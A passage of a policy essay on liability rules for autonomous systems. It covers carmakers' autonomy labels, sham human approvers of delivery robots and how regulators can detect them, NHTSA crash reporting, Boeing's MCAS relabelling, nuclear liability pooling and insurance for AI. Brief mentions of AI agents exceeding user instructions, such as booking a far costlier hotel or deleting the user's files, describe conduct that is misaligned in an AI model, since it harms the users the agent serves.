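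The companies mostly blame the product. BMW cited limited customer benefit and a lack of demand, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*. Mercedes told WardsAuto that it had reconsidered the value to customers and the difficulty of certifying a Level 3 car state by state in the US. Stellantis cited cost, complex validation and weak consumer interest. Analysts give liability more weight. TechInsights (2026) lists it among the reasons carmakers cite, and S&P Global names it as a main cause of the shift.

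Liability probably contributed, but these Level 3 systems would have struggled under any rule. BMW charged €6,000 for one that worked only on motorways at up to 60 km/h, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026). The Level 2 package expected to replace it costs €1,450 in another BMW model and steers hands-free at up to 130 km/h. Claims Journal's *Carmakers Push Toward ‘Eyes-Off’ Driving, Raising Questions of Safety, Liability* (2026) quotes John Krafcik, a former head of Waymo, as saying that "the juice isn’t worth the squeeze". Carmakers have not given up on Level 3 for good, since Mercedes plans a new version that works at up to 81 mph (130 km/h).

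So far this looks like restraint, because the system changed along with its label. Mercedes's Level 2 cars lack the backup steering, braking and power that its engineers say Level 3 needs, so a driver has to be ready to take over. The UN rules for these systems also require constant monitoring of the driver. But the new Mercedes system, unlike the old one, handles city traffic. The driver now carries more of the responsibility even though the car does more of the driving. If drivers stop watching the road and the monitoring fails to detect it, the change will amount to relabelling, even though nobody at Mercedes decided on it.

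### The approver who never looks

Suppose the firm that builds and runs the delivery robots hires someone to click "approve" on every consent request from a large fleet, which costs 300 a year per robot. Nobody looks at the crossings, so expected harm is 3,500, the same as at observer level. The robots still legally count as approver-level, so victims recover only 20% of that, or 700, while a firm that declared observer level would pay 3,500. The sham saves the firm 2,800 in payments, or 2,500 after the cost of the clicking.

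If a regulator has a 10% chance of catching a false declaration each year, the penalty must exceed 25,000 per robot to make an honest declaration the better choice. For a fleet of 500 robots, that is 12.5 million. A firm with 5 million in assets can lose at most 10,000 per robot, so the chance of detection would have to exceed 25% to deter it. Where small firms can't pay a large enough penalty, legislators have to fund more inspection.

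A smaller penalty would also change the firm's behaviour, though perhaps not in the way legislators want. Real approvers cost the firm 2,800 a year per robot (800 in payments and 2,000 in extra running costs), which is 1,800 more than the sham, and the firm goes back to them once the penalty passes 18,000. With these figures, that leaves society worse off, because the approvers cost money and the robots cause more harm with them than without. Enforcing a badly placed boundary can therefore do more damage than tolerating some evasion of it. Tolerating evasion does more damage if robots are dangerous without supervision. If harm without real approval were 7,000, the sham would still save the firm money, but victims would bear 5,600 of the harm and society would be 1,300 worse off than with real approvers.

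The reward for the sham depends on how much victims recover below the boundary.

| Recovery at approver level | Firm pays under the sham, with clicking | Gain over honest observer level | Penalty needed at 10% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,000 | 2,500 | 25,000 |
| 60% | 2,400 | 1,100 | 11,000 |
| 80% | 3,100 | 400 | 4,000 |
| 100% | 3,800 | −300 | none |

This is another argument for a slope or a single strict rule. Under a single strict rule, the firm would pay 300 a year for a label that saves it no money.

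Human approval can also become a sham without anyone intending it. A manager who is short of staff gives each approver twenty robots instead of five, the queue grows, and the approvers start approving requests without checking them. A pedestrian hit by one of the robots is in the same position as if the firm had planned the deception. The liability rule for the accident should therefore depend on what the approvers do, and only the penalty should depend on whether the firm meant to mislead.

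### Testing whether approvers ever refuse

In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin wants courts to distinguish meaningful oversight from "warm body" roles, in which the operator has no influence over the outcome. The easiest way to tell which one a firm has is to check whether its approvers ever refuse.

If, as before, one consent request in 200 is dangerous and a careful approver catches 90% of those, the approver refuses 0.45% of all requests. The chance that such an approver never refuses is about 41% over 200 requests but only about 1% over 1,000. A robot that asks for consent ten times a day makes 200 requests in about three weeks and 1,000 in a little over three months, so a regulator can learn a lot from one quarter's log of a single robot but very little from three weeks of it.

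Even a careful approver may approve every request if the robot has become so good that it asks only when the road is clear. The firm doesn't deserve a penalty in that case, but the robot still belongs at observer level because the approver is preventing almost no harm.

Refusal rates are easy to fake. A firm can tell its staff to refuse one request in 200 at random, which produces a plausible log but stops almost no dangerous crossings. The regulator can detect this by inserting recordings of dangerous crossings into the queue, with the robot staying where it is whatever the answer. Out of 20 planted requests, a careful approver refuses about 18, someone who catches 30% of dangers refuses about six, and someone refusing at random probably refuses none. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans. The tests take little staff time. The main expense is producing scenes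 that staff can't tell from live ones, and replacing them once people learn to recognise them.

Staff who know that approving a planted request will count against them may also start refusing safe crossings, which would delay the groceries.

Designers can make careless approval harder. Htin describes "friction roles", which slow a person down on purpose. For example, a sentencing system could require judges to enter their own reasoning before it shows them a risk score. The robot's approver could similarly have to mark the nearest moving vehicle on a screen before the approval button works. If that takes ten seconds and the robot asks ten times a day, this adds up to about ten hours of staff time per robot per year. Htin would treat a high-stakes system without such friction as defectively designed if its operators grow complacent. That rule seems right for a busy junction but excessive for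 a quiet side street, where the extra step would only teach people to mark the vehicle as mechanically as they used to click.

### Full Self-Driving in California

California's rules for autonomous vehicles apply to SAE Levels 3 to 5, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) doesn't regulate Level 2. The rules cover vehicles whose technology can drive without a person's "active physical control or monitoring", according to the trucking magazine Land Line. In a March 2021 call with the department, Tesla indicated that its Full Self-Driving software was still at Level 2 (The Truth About Cars, *Tesla Confesses to California DMV Self-Driving Tech is Overhyped*, 2021).

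The Level 2 classification spared Tesla a good deal of disclosure. By January 2022 the department was reconsidering it. If the classification changed, Tesla would have to file public reports of every crash its cars had on public roads, even under manual control, and of how often the software disengaged (Insurance Journal, 2022). The incentive to stay at Level 2 has grown since then, because from 1 July 2026 California police can issue notices of noncompliance for autonomous vehicles, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

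SAE's standard supports Tesla's position because it grades a feature by the role its design gives the driver, and Tesla says its features need a fully attentive driver. But California's definition also refers to what the technology is capable of, and as the software improves, it becomes harder to call it incapable of driving unwatched. Whether this was relabelling depends on whether drivers were actually attentive. Detailed crash and disengagement records would help to answer that, but whether California received them depended on the classification.

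Meanwhile, the product's name suggested something quite different to buyers. In December 2025 the California DMV decided that "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading names that broke state law (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*). A company gains most from a label when it can describe its product as highly autonomous to customers and barely autonomous to regulators. Forbidding the name takes away the advantage with customers but not the one with regulators.

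### Thirty seconds before the crash

Federal reporting covers part of the gap. Since 2021 the road safety agency NHTSA has required carmakers to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems as well as more autonomous ones. A weakness of such a duty is that a system can hand back control just before impact. In 2022 NHTSA reported that in 16 Tesla crashes at scenes with emergency or road-maintenance vehicles, Autopilot had given up control on average less than a second before impact. A rule based only on who was in control at the moment of impact would have treated the driver as driving alone. The late handovers aren't evidence that Tesla designed Autopilot to escape blame, since a system that recognises a danger too late will also hand over too late.

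NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, keeps a 30-second window so that a system still counts as engaged if it switches off just before a crash. The system counts as engaged if it was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until the crash ended. Attempts to switch the system on also count, even if it rejected or aborted them. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers more than 800 metres in 30 seconds, so a system would have to predict the crash from that distance to switch off before the window, and a system that could do that could brake instead.

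The order still requires less reporting for Level 2 systems. Firms must report a crash within five days if someone dies or goes to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist is hit, or an airbag opens. For Levels 3 to 5 only, they must also report within five days any crash in which a vehicle needs towing, and report monthly on crashes that only damage property. Firms can ask NHTSA to keep confidential three items that an outsider checking the label would want: the software version, whether the car was within its intended operating conditions, and the written account of the crash. Failing to report can cost $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

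Even with these definitions, NHTSA found that firms had reported Level 2 systems as automated driving, and vice versa, under earlier versions of the order. Mistakes that bring a firm heavier duties seem more likely to come from confusion than from strategy. In a May 2026 notice, *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, NHTSA sought approval to collect the reports for three more years.

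If a robot drops from the observer to the approver setting in the 30 seconds before an accident, a liability rule could treat the accident as observer-level. Few accidents would fall inside this window by coincidence. If a robot's setting drops twice a day, the windows total one minute, or 0.07% of the day.

A rigid time window causes the most trouble when a person took over for a good reason. Suppose an observer sees a child run out, seizes the controls, avoids the child and then carelessly steers into a cyclist 20 seconds later. The window would make the developer liable for the observer's carelessness. That mistake means one extra form in reporting to a regulator, but it could cost the developer a great deal in a lawsuit. For liability, the window should therefore create a presumption against the developer that the log can rebut.

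The look-back period must also suit the system. Thirty seconds is ample for a car or a delivery robot, but too short for a software agent that schedules a payment on Monday, is switched to a supervised setting on Tuesday and sends the money on Friday. For such agents, the rule should be based on the setting in use when the agent made the decision that led to the harm, however long ago that was.

### The 737 MAX and the price of a category

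Boeing's 737 MAX is an example of relabelling by a firm that knew exactly how much crossing a boundary would cost. The plane's larger engines made it more likely to pitch upward in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down without a command from the pilots. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, uses Boeing's internal records to trace how the company presented this software.

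For the Boeing 737 MAX, the boundary was a pilot training category. A 2011 contract required Boeing to cut the price of each MAX it delivered to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided that pilots of the previous 737 needed a simulator course before flying the MAX. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the category could cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

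At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to the existing Speed Trim system. According to the minutes, calling it a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed. In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the plane's stabilizer. Within hours, it asked the FAA to let it remove references to MCAS from the flight crew's manual, and the FAA officials who consented didn't know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether anyone had coordinated the two steps. That August the FAA provisionally approved training without a simulator.

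Faulty readings from a sensor later set off MCAS on two flights. The pilots could not recover, and the crashes killed 346 people. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to such an activation and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing told the committee that it was not required to share the documents recording that test.

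By early 2020, Boeing had estimated the cost of the crashes at nearly $19 billion. A loss that large should have outweighed the Southwest discount for anyone who put the risk of such a disaster above 1 or 2%. It deterred nobody, presumably because the people deciding thought the risk was much lower or never connected it with the discount. Checking the label beforehand is therefore much better than relying on a penalty that comes only after a catastrophe.

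The wider certificate had a similar weakness. Boeing sought approval for the MAX as a changed version of a plane first certified in 1967. In 2012 the FAA found the change significant, so current safety rules applied except where Boeing could justify exceptions. A review panel of aviation authorities later concluded that the FAA had followed its process for changed products, but that the process was better at assessing separate changes than their cumulative effect. Boeing had listed 201 significant changes. Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with the regulations, and the committee took that as proof that the regulations were flawed.

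An AI developer could cross a boundary in the same way, by removing consent requests a few at a time in updates each too small to attract attention. A regulator should therefore compare the whole system with its declared level at fixed intervals, such as once a year, as well as reviewing each update.

### Judging the function instead of the label

A drafter could respond to all of these cases by having courts ignore labels and apply the rule that fits what the system did and what the person could do. Tax courts similarly look past the form of a transaction to its substance. If a court finds that an approver was clicking without looking, it applies observer-level liability and the 2,800 saving disappears.

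Its main weakness is that somebody has to raise the issue. If a broken wrist costs the victim 15,000 and a dispute over the level costs 40,000, the victim will not challenge the label. But the 500-robot sham deprives victims of 1.4 million a year, 35 times the cost of one dispute. A finding against the firm should therefore apply to its whole fleet for as long as the practice lasted, so that later victims can rely on it without proving the sham again.

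Uncertainty about classification also raises costs for honest firms. Suppose courts mistakenly apply strict liability to 5% of accidents involving robots that really are approver-level. An honest firm then expects to pay 160 more per robot each year (5% of 3,200), which makes keeping its robots at that level slightly less attractive. Courts can limit these mistakes by reclassifying a firm's robots only when approvers lapse repeatedly over weeks or months. A single lapse by an otherwise attentive approver is ordinary carelessness, and the fault rule already compensates its victim.

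Htin would shift the burden of proof. If a harm has no explanation, courts would presume that the developer was negligent unless it could show that it had followed a recognised risk-management standard. This helps victims who can't see inside the system. But a firm whose human approver clicks "approve" without checking can still produce excellent paperwork, and a defence based on documents encourages it to. Courts should give more weight to results from requests planted to test the approver, which are much harder to fake than written procedures.

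Legislators could also hold a firm to the highest level of autonomy it claims anywhere, including in its advertising. This would cost almost nothing to enforce, and firms would no longer benefit from telling buyers one thing and regulators another. Firms would respond with vaguer advertising, which would tell buyers less about what a system can do, but that would harm them less than being misled.

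### Contracts, borders and subsidiaries

A contract can make someone a nominal approver even if they never click anything. If the lease says that the customer's staff must review every crossing, the developer can cite that clause after an accident, even if its screen gives staff two seconds to answer. Similarly, a software agent's terms can require the user to check everything it does, although people buy agents to avoid that work.

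A third company's terms can also make the customer bear an agent's losses. According to ActuIA, JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details will bear the losses it causes. The bank didn't build the agent and has a reasonable case for refusing to pay. But if the agent's developer has also disclaimed the loss, it falls on the customer, who is least able to prevent it. The EU's product liability directive bars clauses that limit a manufacturer's liability to victims, but it doesn't cover purely financial losses.

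In the US, Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would impose non-waivable duties of care on providers of consumer agents. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't specify who pays when an agent exceeds its instructions, for example by booking a far more expensive New York hotel than the user expected. A non-waivable duty protects users less if they can still be left to bear the loss.

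Limits on disclaimers raise prices, but often only slightly. If one booking in 1,000 goes wrong and costs 300 to put right, making the provider pay adds 0.30 to each booking. Users might then give sloppier instructions, so the law could have them bear a small fixed part of each loss, much as US law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised charges at $50. The limits should protect injured outsiders, consumers and small deployers. Two large firms should remain free to divide the risk between themselves, as long as victims can recover from both.

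Contracts can also move liability toward the developer without changing the system's autonomy level. The Chinese carmaker BYD promised to cover crashes under its automated parking function, and by its own figures the share of owners using it rose from 21% to 93%, according to Ride AI's *BYD Will Pay You If Its ADAS Crashes*. This suggests that some makers could profit by accepting more liability than the system's level requires.

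Firms can choose among jurisdictions as well as contracts. S&P Global reports that only a few countries have adopted the UN standard that Level 3 systems need into national law, whereas BMW's certified Level 2 system can go on sale in 60 countries. This makes the lower level worth more to a carmaker than any single country's liability rule would suggest. Firms can also claim a higher level when it is useful. Ride AI reports that Tesla certified its own robotaxis as Level 4 in Texas as a new state law took effect in May 2026, the first time it had claimed that level anywhere. A robotaxi isn't the same product as a customer's car, so this isn't an example of one system under two labels, but it does show how much depends on the developer's own declaration.

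A delivery robot company gains little by moving its headquarters, because courts usually apply the law of the place where the accident happened. Harm caused by software agents is harder to locate, and their terms of service often specify the governing law. Those terms shouldn't bind an injured stranger who never agreed to them. An inexpensive safeguard is to make developers disclose the autonomy level they have declared elsewhere for the same software and explain any difference. A common international scale would work better but would take years to negotiate and be slow to change afterwards.

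No definition of autonomy can stop a firm from using its corporate structure to limit its liability. The robot firm could lease its 500 robots to a subsidiary with 200,000 in assets. At observer level, victims' claims would average 1.75 million a year. If the first judgments arrived after a year, that year's victims would have only the 200,000 to share. The parent could then take the robots back and lease them to a new subsidiary with the same assets. If it did this every year, strict liability would cost it 400 per robot a year instead of 3,500. Outsourcing the approvers to a contractor has a similar effect, because a company with few assets is then at fault for careless approvals.

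The firm that controls the robot's design and updates should be directly liable to victims, whoever operates the machine. A firm that outsources approvals should be liable for the contractor's carelessness as if it were its own. These rules would mainly burden honest arrangements, since investors may hesitate to back small operators if the parent company can be held liable. They also would not help victims of an independent start-up that declares its autonomy level truthfully but cannot pay for one serious accident.

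## Match oversight and insurance to the level

A start-up can declare its robots' autonomy level truthfully and still have little reason to prevent the worst accidents. Suppose the firm is worth 5 million and has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing 50 million in harm, for example because a faulty update sends its whole fleet into traffic at once. The expected harm is 50,000 a year. But the firm can't lose more than the 5 million it has, so even under strict liability it expects to pay only 5,000 a year. A safeguard that removed the risk for 20,000 a year would leave society 30,000 a year better off, but the firm wouldn't buy it.

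### Firms that can't pay and firms that victims can't find

A firm may also escape payment because victims don't know whom to sue. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts both problems into one formula. A firm that spends x on care expects total costs of

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where p(x) is the chance of an accident, q the chance that victims sue, h the harm and y the firm's assets. The last term is whichever is smaller, the harm or the assets. If victims trace the accident to the start-up only half the time, its expected payment falls from 5,000 to 2,500.

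Courts can raise damages to make up for a low q, the probability that a victim finds the right defendant. If one victim in four does, quadruple damages restore the firm's incentive to take care. But a firm worth 5 million can pay quadruple damages only for harms of up to 1.25 million.

Inability to pay weakens strict liability more than it weakens an accurate fault rule. Suppose a precaution costs the start-up 4,000 a year and halves the chance of the 50 million accident. Under strict liability, the precaution cuts the firm's expected payment from 5,000 to 2,500, so the firm skips it. Under the fault rule, if a court would call skipping it careless, taking the precaution removes the whole 5,000, so the firm takes it. Moving small developers to strict liability as autonomy rises could therefore make them less careful. The fault rule loses this advantage if victims could prove the carelessness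 only one time in five, because the precaution would then save the firm only 1,000.

More autonomy makes very large losses more likely, since nobody checks each step and a mistake can repeat many times before anyone notices. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) adds that many firms will build their agents on a few general-purpose models, so one model's failure could affect many applications at once.

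### Why use liability and regulation together

Safety regulation doesn't depend on a firm's wealth or on whether victims can find the firm, but regulators know less than firms do about each firm's risks. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compares liability and regulation on these three points and on administrative costs. He concludes that liability suits the typical accident between a careless party and a victim, while major hazards to health or the environment need direct regulation.

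Suppose half of all robot firms work in quiet streets and half in busy city centres, and the regulator can't tell them apart. Basic testing costs 1,000 per robot a year and full testing 3,000. In quiet streets, expected harm is 3,000 without testing, 1,000 with basic testing and 500 with full testing. In city centres it is 20,000, 10,000 and 4,000. Because of the problems above, firms expect to pay only 40% of the harm they cause.

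| Policy | Quiet streets: testing and total cost | City centre: testing and total cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | None, 3,000 | Full, 7,000 | 5,000 |
| Regulation alone (full testing for all) | Full, 3,500 | Full, 7,000 | 5,250 |
| Basic testing required, plus liability | Basic, 2,000 | Full, 7,000 | 4,500 |

Combining the standard with liability does best because the standard makes firms in quiet streets do some testing, and liability leads city-centre firms to do more than the standard requires. The regulator can therefore set a lower standard than it would need without liability, which is also the general result of Shavell's model.

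Combining regulation with liability doesn't always help. If firms expected to pay for only 10% of the harm, city-centre firms would stop at basic testing. The regulator would then do better to require full testing from everyone, and liability would add nothing. If firms expected to pay for all of the harm, liability alone would be enough.

Regulation also costs more to enforce than negligence liability. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, points out that courts judge a firm's care only after harm occurs, whereas a regulator has to check firms that never hurt anyone. If inspections cost 1,000 per robot each year, and one robot in 100 has an accident each year that leads to a dispute over fault costing 40,000, inspections cost 600 more per robot than disputes. To be worth it, they have to prevent at least that much more harm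 than liability would.

### Which duties to start at which level

Any robot on a public pavement should be registered, starting at operator level, because a pedestrian it injures needs to find the owner no matter who was steering. A number plate might cost 20 a year, whereas a firm under strict liability at observer level would avoid 350 a year in payments if one victim in ten couldn't identify the robot.

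Incident reporting starts to be worth its cost at collaborator level, where it becomes hard to tell whether a person or the software caused an accident. Regulators can also use reports from many firms to find risks that no single firm can see. Shavell extends his model to this case and finds that a safety standard can correct for firms that underestimate a danger. Suppose reporting costs 200 per robot a year.

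Outside audits make sense from approver level, because approvers may stop paying attention. Attentive approvers prevent 700 of harm per robot. If an audit costs 200,000 a year for a robot model with 500 machines in use, that is 400 per robot, and the audit pays for itself if it preserves 57% of that benefit. For a grocer with twelve robots, the same audit would cost almost 17,000 per robot, so the duty should fall on the developer. Haykel describes a "carrot" that would give firms immunity from liability in exchange for audits and disclosure. This would lose the advantage of the combined approach, because audited firms in city centres would no longer have a financial reason to exceed the audit's standard.

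Licensing, which requires a firm to get permission before it starts, is worth the delay only for systems that could cause a disaster. If a licence takes six months and moving to observer level is worth 2,500 a year per robot, a fleet of 500 loses 625,000 by waiting. If licensing removed the start-up's 1-in-1,000 annual chance of a 50 million accident, it would take more than twelve years to make up that loss. For an unsupervised agent with the same chance of doing 5 billion in damage to a power grid, making up the same loss would take about six weeks. Reed and colleagues observe that regulation of fully autonomous machines tends to rely on testing and certification before use, and argue that supervision after the fact no longer controls the risk.

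A minimum capital rule would make the start-up raise and hold another 45 million so that it could pay for its worst accident. If holding this money costs the firm 2% a year more than it earns from investing it, the rule costs 900,000 a year, or 18 times the expected harm. Capital is a reasonable alternative to insurance for a large developer that already has it, but requiring it of every firm would mostly keep small firms out.

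Compulsory insurance lowers costs because an insurer spreads the risk over many customers. It should start at operator level, much as drivers need car insurance, and the required cover should rise with autonomy. A robot that a person steers might need enough cover for one serious injury, while a fleet at observer level might need enough for the same error repeated across a city.

Whether insurance makes the start-up more careful depends on how the insurer sets the premium. The fair premium for covering the whole 50 million is 50,000 a year. If the insurer can see the firm's safeguards and price them, the firm will buy the 20,000 safeguard because it saves 50,000 in premiums. If the insurer charges the same premium whatever the firm does, the firm has no reason to take care, and will be less careful than it was without insurance, when it had its own 5 million to lose. A law that requires insurance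 should therefore give insurers access to the logs.

### Duties that enlarge the step

Starting all these duties at observer level, together with strict liability, enlarges the step between approver and observer level. In the earlier slope example, where victims recovered 60% of their losses at approver level, a firm gained 900 a year by moving a robot up to observer level. Suppose reporting, audits and the extra insurance all begin at observer level, and the insurer's costs and profit add 500 to the 200 and 400 above. These costs total 1,100, so the firm would lose 200 a year by moving up and would keep the robot at approver level.

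If reporting and audits already apply at approver level, moving up adds only the 500, and the firm gains 400. But the earlier boundaries become more expensive to cross, which matters if the gains from autonomy there are small. At each boundary, drafters should add the change in liability to the cost of every duty, including duties that other agencies impose.

### The Price-Anderson Act

Since 1957, American nuclear power has had a liability scheme designed to change. At the time, private insurers would cover only $60 million for a nuclear accident, and power companies and their suppliers told Congress that they would probably stay out of the industry without some limit on liability. The Price-Anderson Act capped total liability for one accident at $560 million, with the operator's insurance paying the first $60 million and the government the next $500 million. *The Price-Anderson Act*, a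 report to Congress (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), traces how the government's share later shrank.

In 1965 Congress decided that each extra dollar of private insurance would replace a dollar of government cover. In 1975 it added a second layer of money from the industry itself. Operators of large reactors pay nothing into this layer in advance, but if an accident anywhere costs more than the insurance covers, each must contribute a "retrospective premium", at first up to $5 million per reactor. The most the government could owe, in millions of dollars, was therefore

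560 − private insurance − 5 × number of large reactors

With $160 million of insurance and 40 reactors, the government would still have owed up to $200 million. Each new licence reduced that share automatically, without a vote in Congress. When the 80th large reactor received its licence in November 1982, the second layer reached $400 million and the government's share fell to zero. After that, each new reactor raised the cap by $5 million.

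The scheme also moved toward strict liability. Since 1966, victims of an accident that the regulator classes as extraordinary have had to prove only their injury, the amount of their loss and that the radioactive material caused it, not that the operator was careless.

Each nuclear site buys $500 million of insurance, and the owners of 95 reactors owe up to about $158 million per reactor after an accident, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. With a small surcharge, the total comes to more than $16 billion. By the end of 2018, insurers had paid about $522 million over 243 alleged incidents, including about $71 million for Three Mile Island. But Arceneaux and colleagues put the damage from the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan at more than $200 billion, over twelve times the current American total. Congress has promised only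 to consider further help with losses above the cap. The cap therefore weakens operators' incentives to prevent accidents, just as limited assets weaken the start-up's, and licensing and inspection have to compensate.

Congress extended this temporary law in 1965, 1975, 1988, 2003 and 2005. It lapsed between 1987 and 1988 and between 2002 and 2006, according to a legislative history on the Department of Energy (2021) website. In 2021 a draft of the report to Congress recommended extending it for ten more years, partly so that legislators could reconsider it as new reactor designs appeared. In 2024 Congress extended the Act to the end of 2065. An industry that depends on a temporary limit will lobby to keep it, and each renewal gives the industry more reason to expect the next.

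The Act also exempts reactors smaller than 100 megawatts from contributing to the second layer, and the old $560 million limit still applies to them. The Congressional Research Service (2018) explained that a planned plant with twelve small reactors would need a single insurance policy of up to $74 million, and the government would pay for damage above that, up to the limit. Large reactors no longer have this government guarantee. A designer choosing between 95 and 105 megawatts therefore has some reason to choose the smaller reactor, although engineering and electricity prices probably matter more.

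Copying the scheme for AI would be difficult. Six developers would have to pledge $2.5 billion each to match the nuclear industry's second layer, and one widely shared flaw could cause several claims at once. An analysis in the 2021 report found that some operators would struggle if they had to pay more than $50 million a year, so a pool's commitments are limited by what its weaker members can afford. The automatic reduction worked because the regulator knew exactly how many reactors there were. Nobody has a comparable count of AI agents, which is another reason to start registration early.

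### What insurers offer for AI agents

Many existing policies don't mention AI, and insurers have begun to address it, mostly by excluding it. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wordings for much of the American industry, introduced an optional exclusion for losses arising from generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or code. It applies to commercial general liability policies, which cover businesses for claims such as injuries to passers-by. The law firm Jones Day (2026) expects many insurers to adopt the exclusion. In 2025 the insurer Berkley introduced a broader "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability insurance. Other insurers may decide to cover AI risks for an extra premium, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

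These exclusions sort systems by technology, which is a poor guide to autonomy. A delivery robot that plans its route with a language model could lose coverage even if a person approves every crossing, while an unsupervised robot running older software could keep it.

Cyber insurers have a different problem. They spent years defining what counts as a hack, and AI agents raise new questions about that definition, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). For example, an agent that deletes its own user's files with a valid password is hard to call an intruder.

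Insurance premiums don't seem to vary systematically with autonomy yet. The insurance broker Lockton warned in November 2026 that autonomous transactions could lead to different underwriting and pricing as human safeguards become less effective (Snape, 2026, *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*). Lockton was describing a possibility, so a firm that keeps its human approvers probably can't count on a discount for them.

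If a legislature makes insurance compulsory while insurers are excluding AI, it may in effect ban the systems it meant to insure. The American nuclear industry avoided this with a specialist pool of insurers, American Nuclear Insurers, which covers the nuclear accidents that ordinary property and liability policies all exclude. A legislature could phase in compulsory insurance for AI agents as cover becomes available, or help set up a similar pool first.

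### Whether insurers would grade better than regulators

If insurers set premiums by risk, they could take over much of the grading. They lose money when they underestimate a risk, while regulators lose little by their own mistakes. They can also change a premium every year and by any amount, so a firm faces no sudden jump at a boundary. Under strict liability, the extra sensor from the earlier example would earn a robot firm a discount of about 500. Weil and colleagues want insurers to tie premiums to safety standards and certification, much as car insurers reward careful drivers. Three of the paper's seven authors work for a Japanese insurance group, which has an interest in this conclusion.

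The argument is strongest for frequent, small accidents. For rare disasters, insurers have few past claims from which to estimate the risk. If 100 insured start-ups each have a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of the 50 million accident, there is a 37% chance that none of them has one in ten years. An insurer that had seen no such accidents could easily conclude that the risk is much lower than it is. Weil and colleagues also expect accidents from incompetence to become rarer as AI improves, while harm from systems that pursue the wrong goals may get worse. Falling claims could then lead insurers to cut premiums just as the chance of a disaster was growing.

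Insurers also base their grades on the claims they expect to pay, which can differ from the harm. In the earlier sham example, each robot causes 3,500 of harm but victims recover only 700. An insurer would cover that fleet at a low premium and has little reason to expose the false label. Competition can make this worse, since a firm can choose the insurer that asks the fewest questions. Insurance contracts are also private, so courts and victims can't see the grades.

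The law should therefore define the autonomy levels, and insurers should price the risk within them. Legislators can still give insurers a reason to check the level a firm claims. If a court finds that a fleet was at observer level, the insurer should have to pay victims at that level even if it charged an approver-level premium, and then recover the difference from the firm. An insurer that might owe 3,500 per robot on a 700 premium would want to see how often the approvers refuse before it sold the policy.

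## Choose what triggers the change

Insurers need to know when the observer-level rule will start to apply to price cover for observer-level robots years ahead, and developers need to know it to decide how many robots to build. Legislators can start the rule on a calendar date or tie it to a measured property of the technology, a share of the market, the completion of technical standards or an official's decision. Each option gives someone a way to speed up or delay the rule.

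| Trigger | Who can manipulate it | How it errs | How far ahead firms can plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar date | Firms that lobby legislators to move it | Early or late, because legislators have to guess the speed of the technology | Years, if they believe the date |
| Measured property | Firms that produce the data | Goes off by chance, or stops tracking what matters | While the trend is steady, plus any notice period |
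| Market share | Large firms, through what they sell and how they classify it | Mostly late, because old products stay in use | Several years, because shares move slowly |
| Standards ready | The experts who write them, many of whom work for the firms | Late, possibly by years | The notice period only |
| Official's decision | Officials and whoever lobbies them | Late, because doing nothing is easiest | The notice period only |

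Starting a liability rule too early usually does less damage than starting it too late. If strict liability for observer-level robots begins two years before any firm uses that setting, it applies to nobody and costs very little. If it begins two years after 500 robots reach that level, victims bear 2.8 million of harm that the firm would otherwise have paid for (2 × 500 × 2,800). An early start does more damage if the rule contains a large step, because firms that anticipate it may never develop the setting.

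Missing standards are a much weaker reason to delay a strict liability rule than to delay a safety duty. A firm can't show that it follows a standard nobody has written, but a court can apply strict liability without one, because the victim has to prove only the harm and its cause.

### Laws with built-in triggers

In *Adaptive AI Laws*, a commentary in the Digest of the Harvard Journal of Law and Technology, Skladany proposes that legislators pass AI laws now that will change automatically later. The commentary describes three devices. A trigger switches on a rule when a set condition is met. A sliding scale tightens a rule gradually as some measure rises. A decision tree contains different rules for different futures, such as limits on children's access to AI if it harms their education and more public money for it if it helps.

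Some developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have made voluntary "if-then" commitments to adopt a particular safeguard once a model has a particular capability. Skladany objects that these commitments don't bind every developer, carry no penalties and leave private firms to decide how much safety is enough. A statute could fix all three problems.

Skladany also expects built-in triggers to make the law more stable, because developers would know in advance which rules would apply to what they build. But part of the proposal's appeal is that legislators could still amend the triggers as the technology develops, and a firm planning for 2030 gets less certainty from a trigger that may change in 2028. The proposal also leaves legislators and their advisers to choose the measures, which is most of the difficulty.

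The measure that triggers the change should be closely tied to the reason for it. Responsibility for the delivery robot should move to its developer when staff can no longer prevent much harm, so one candidate is how often staff have to stop a robot at a crossing. Suppose responsibility moves once staff stop robots at fewer than one crossing in 1,000. If the true rate is 1.2 in 1,000 and the regulator samples 10,000 crossings each quarter, it will find 12 stops on average. But in about 24% of quarters it will find fewer than ten by chance, and responsibility will move too soon. With a sample of 100,000 crossings, the chance of this error falls to about 3%.

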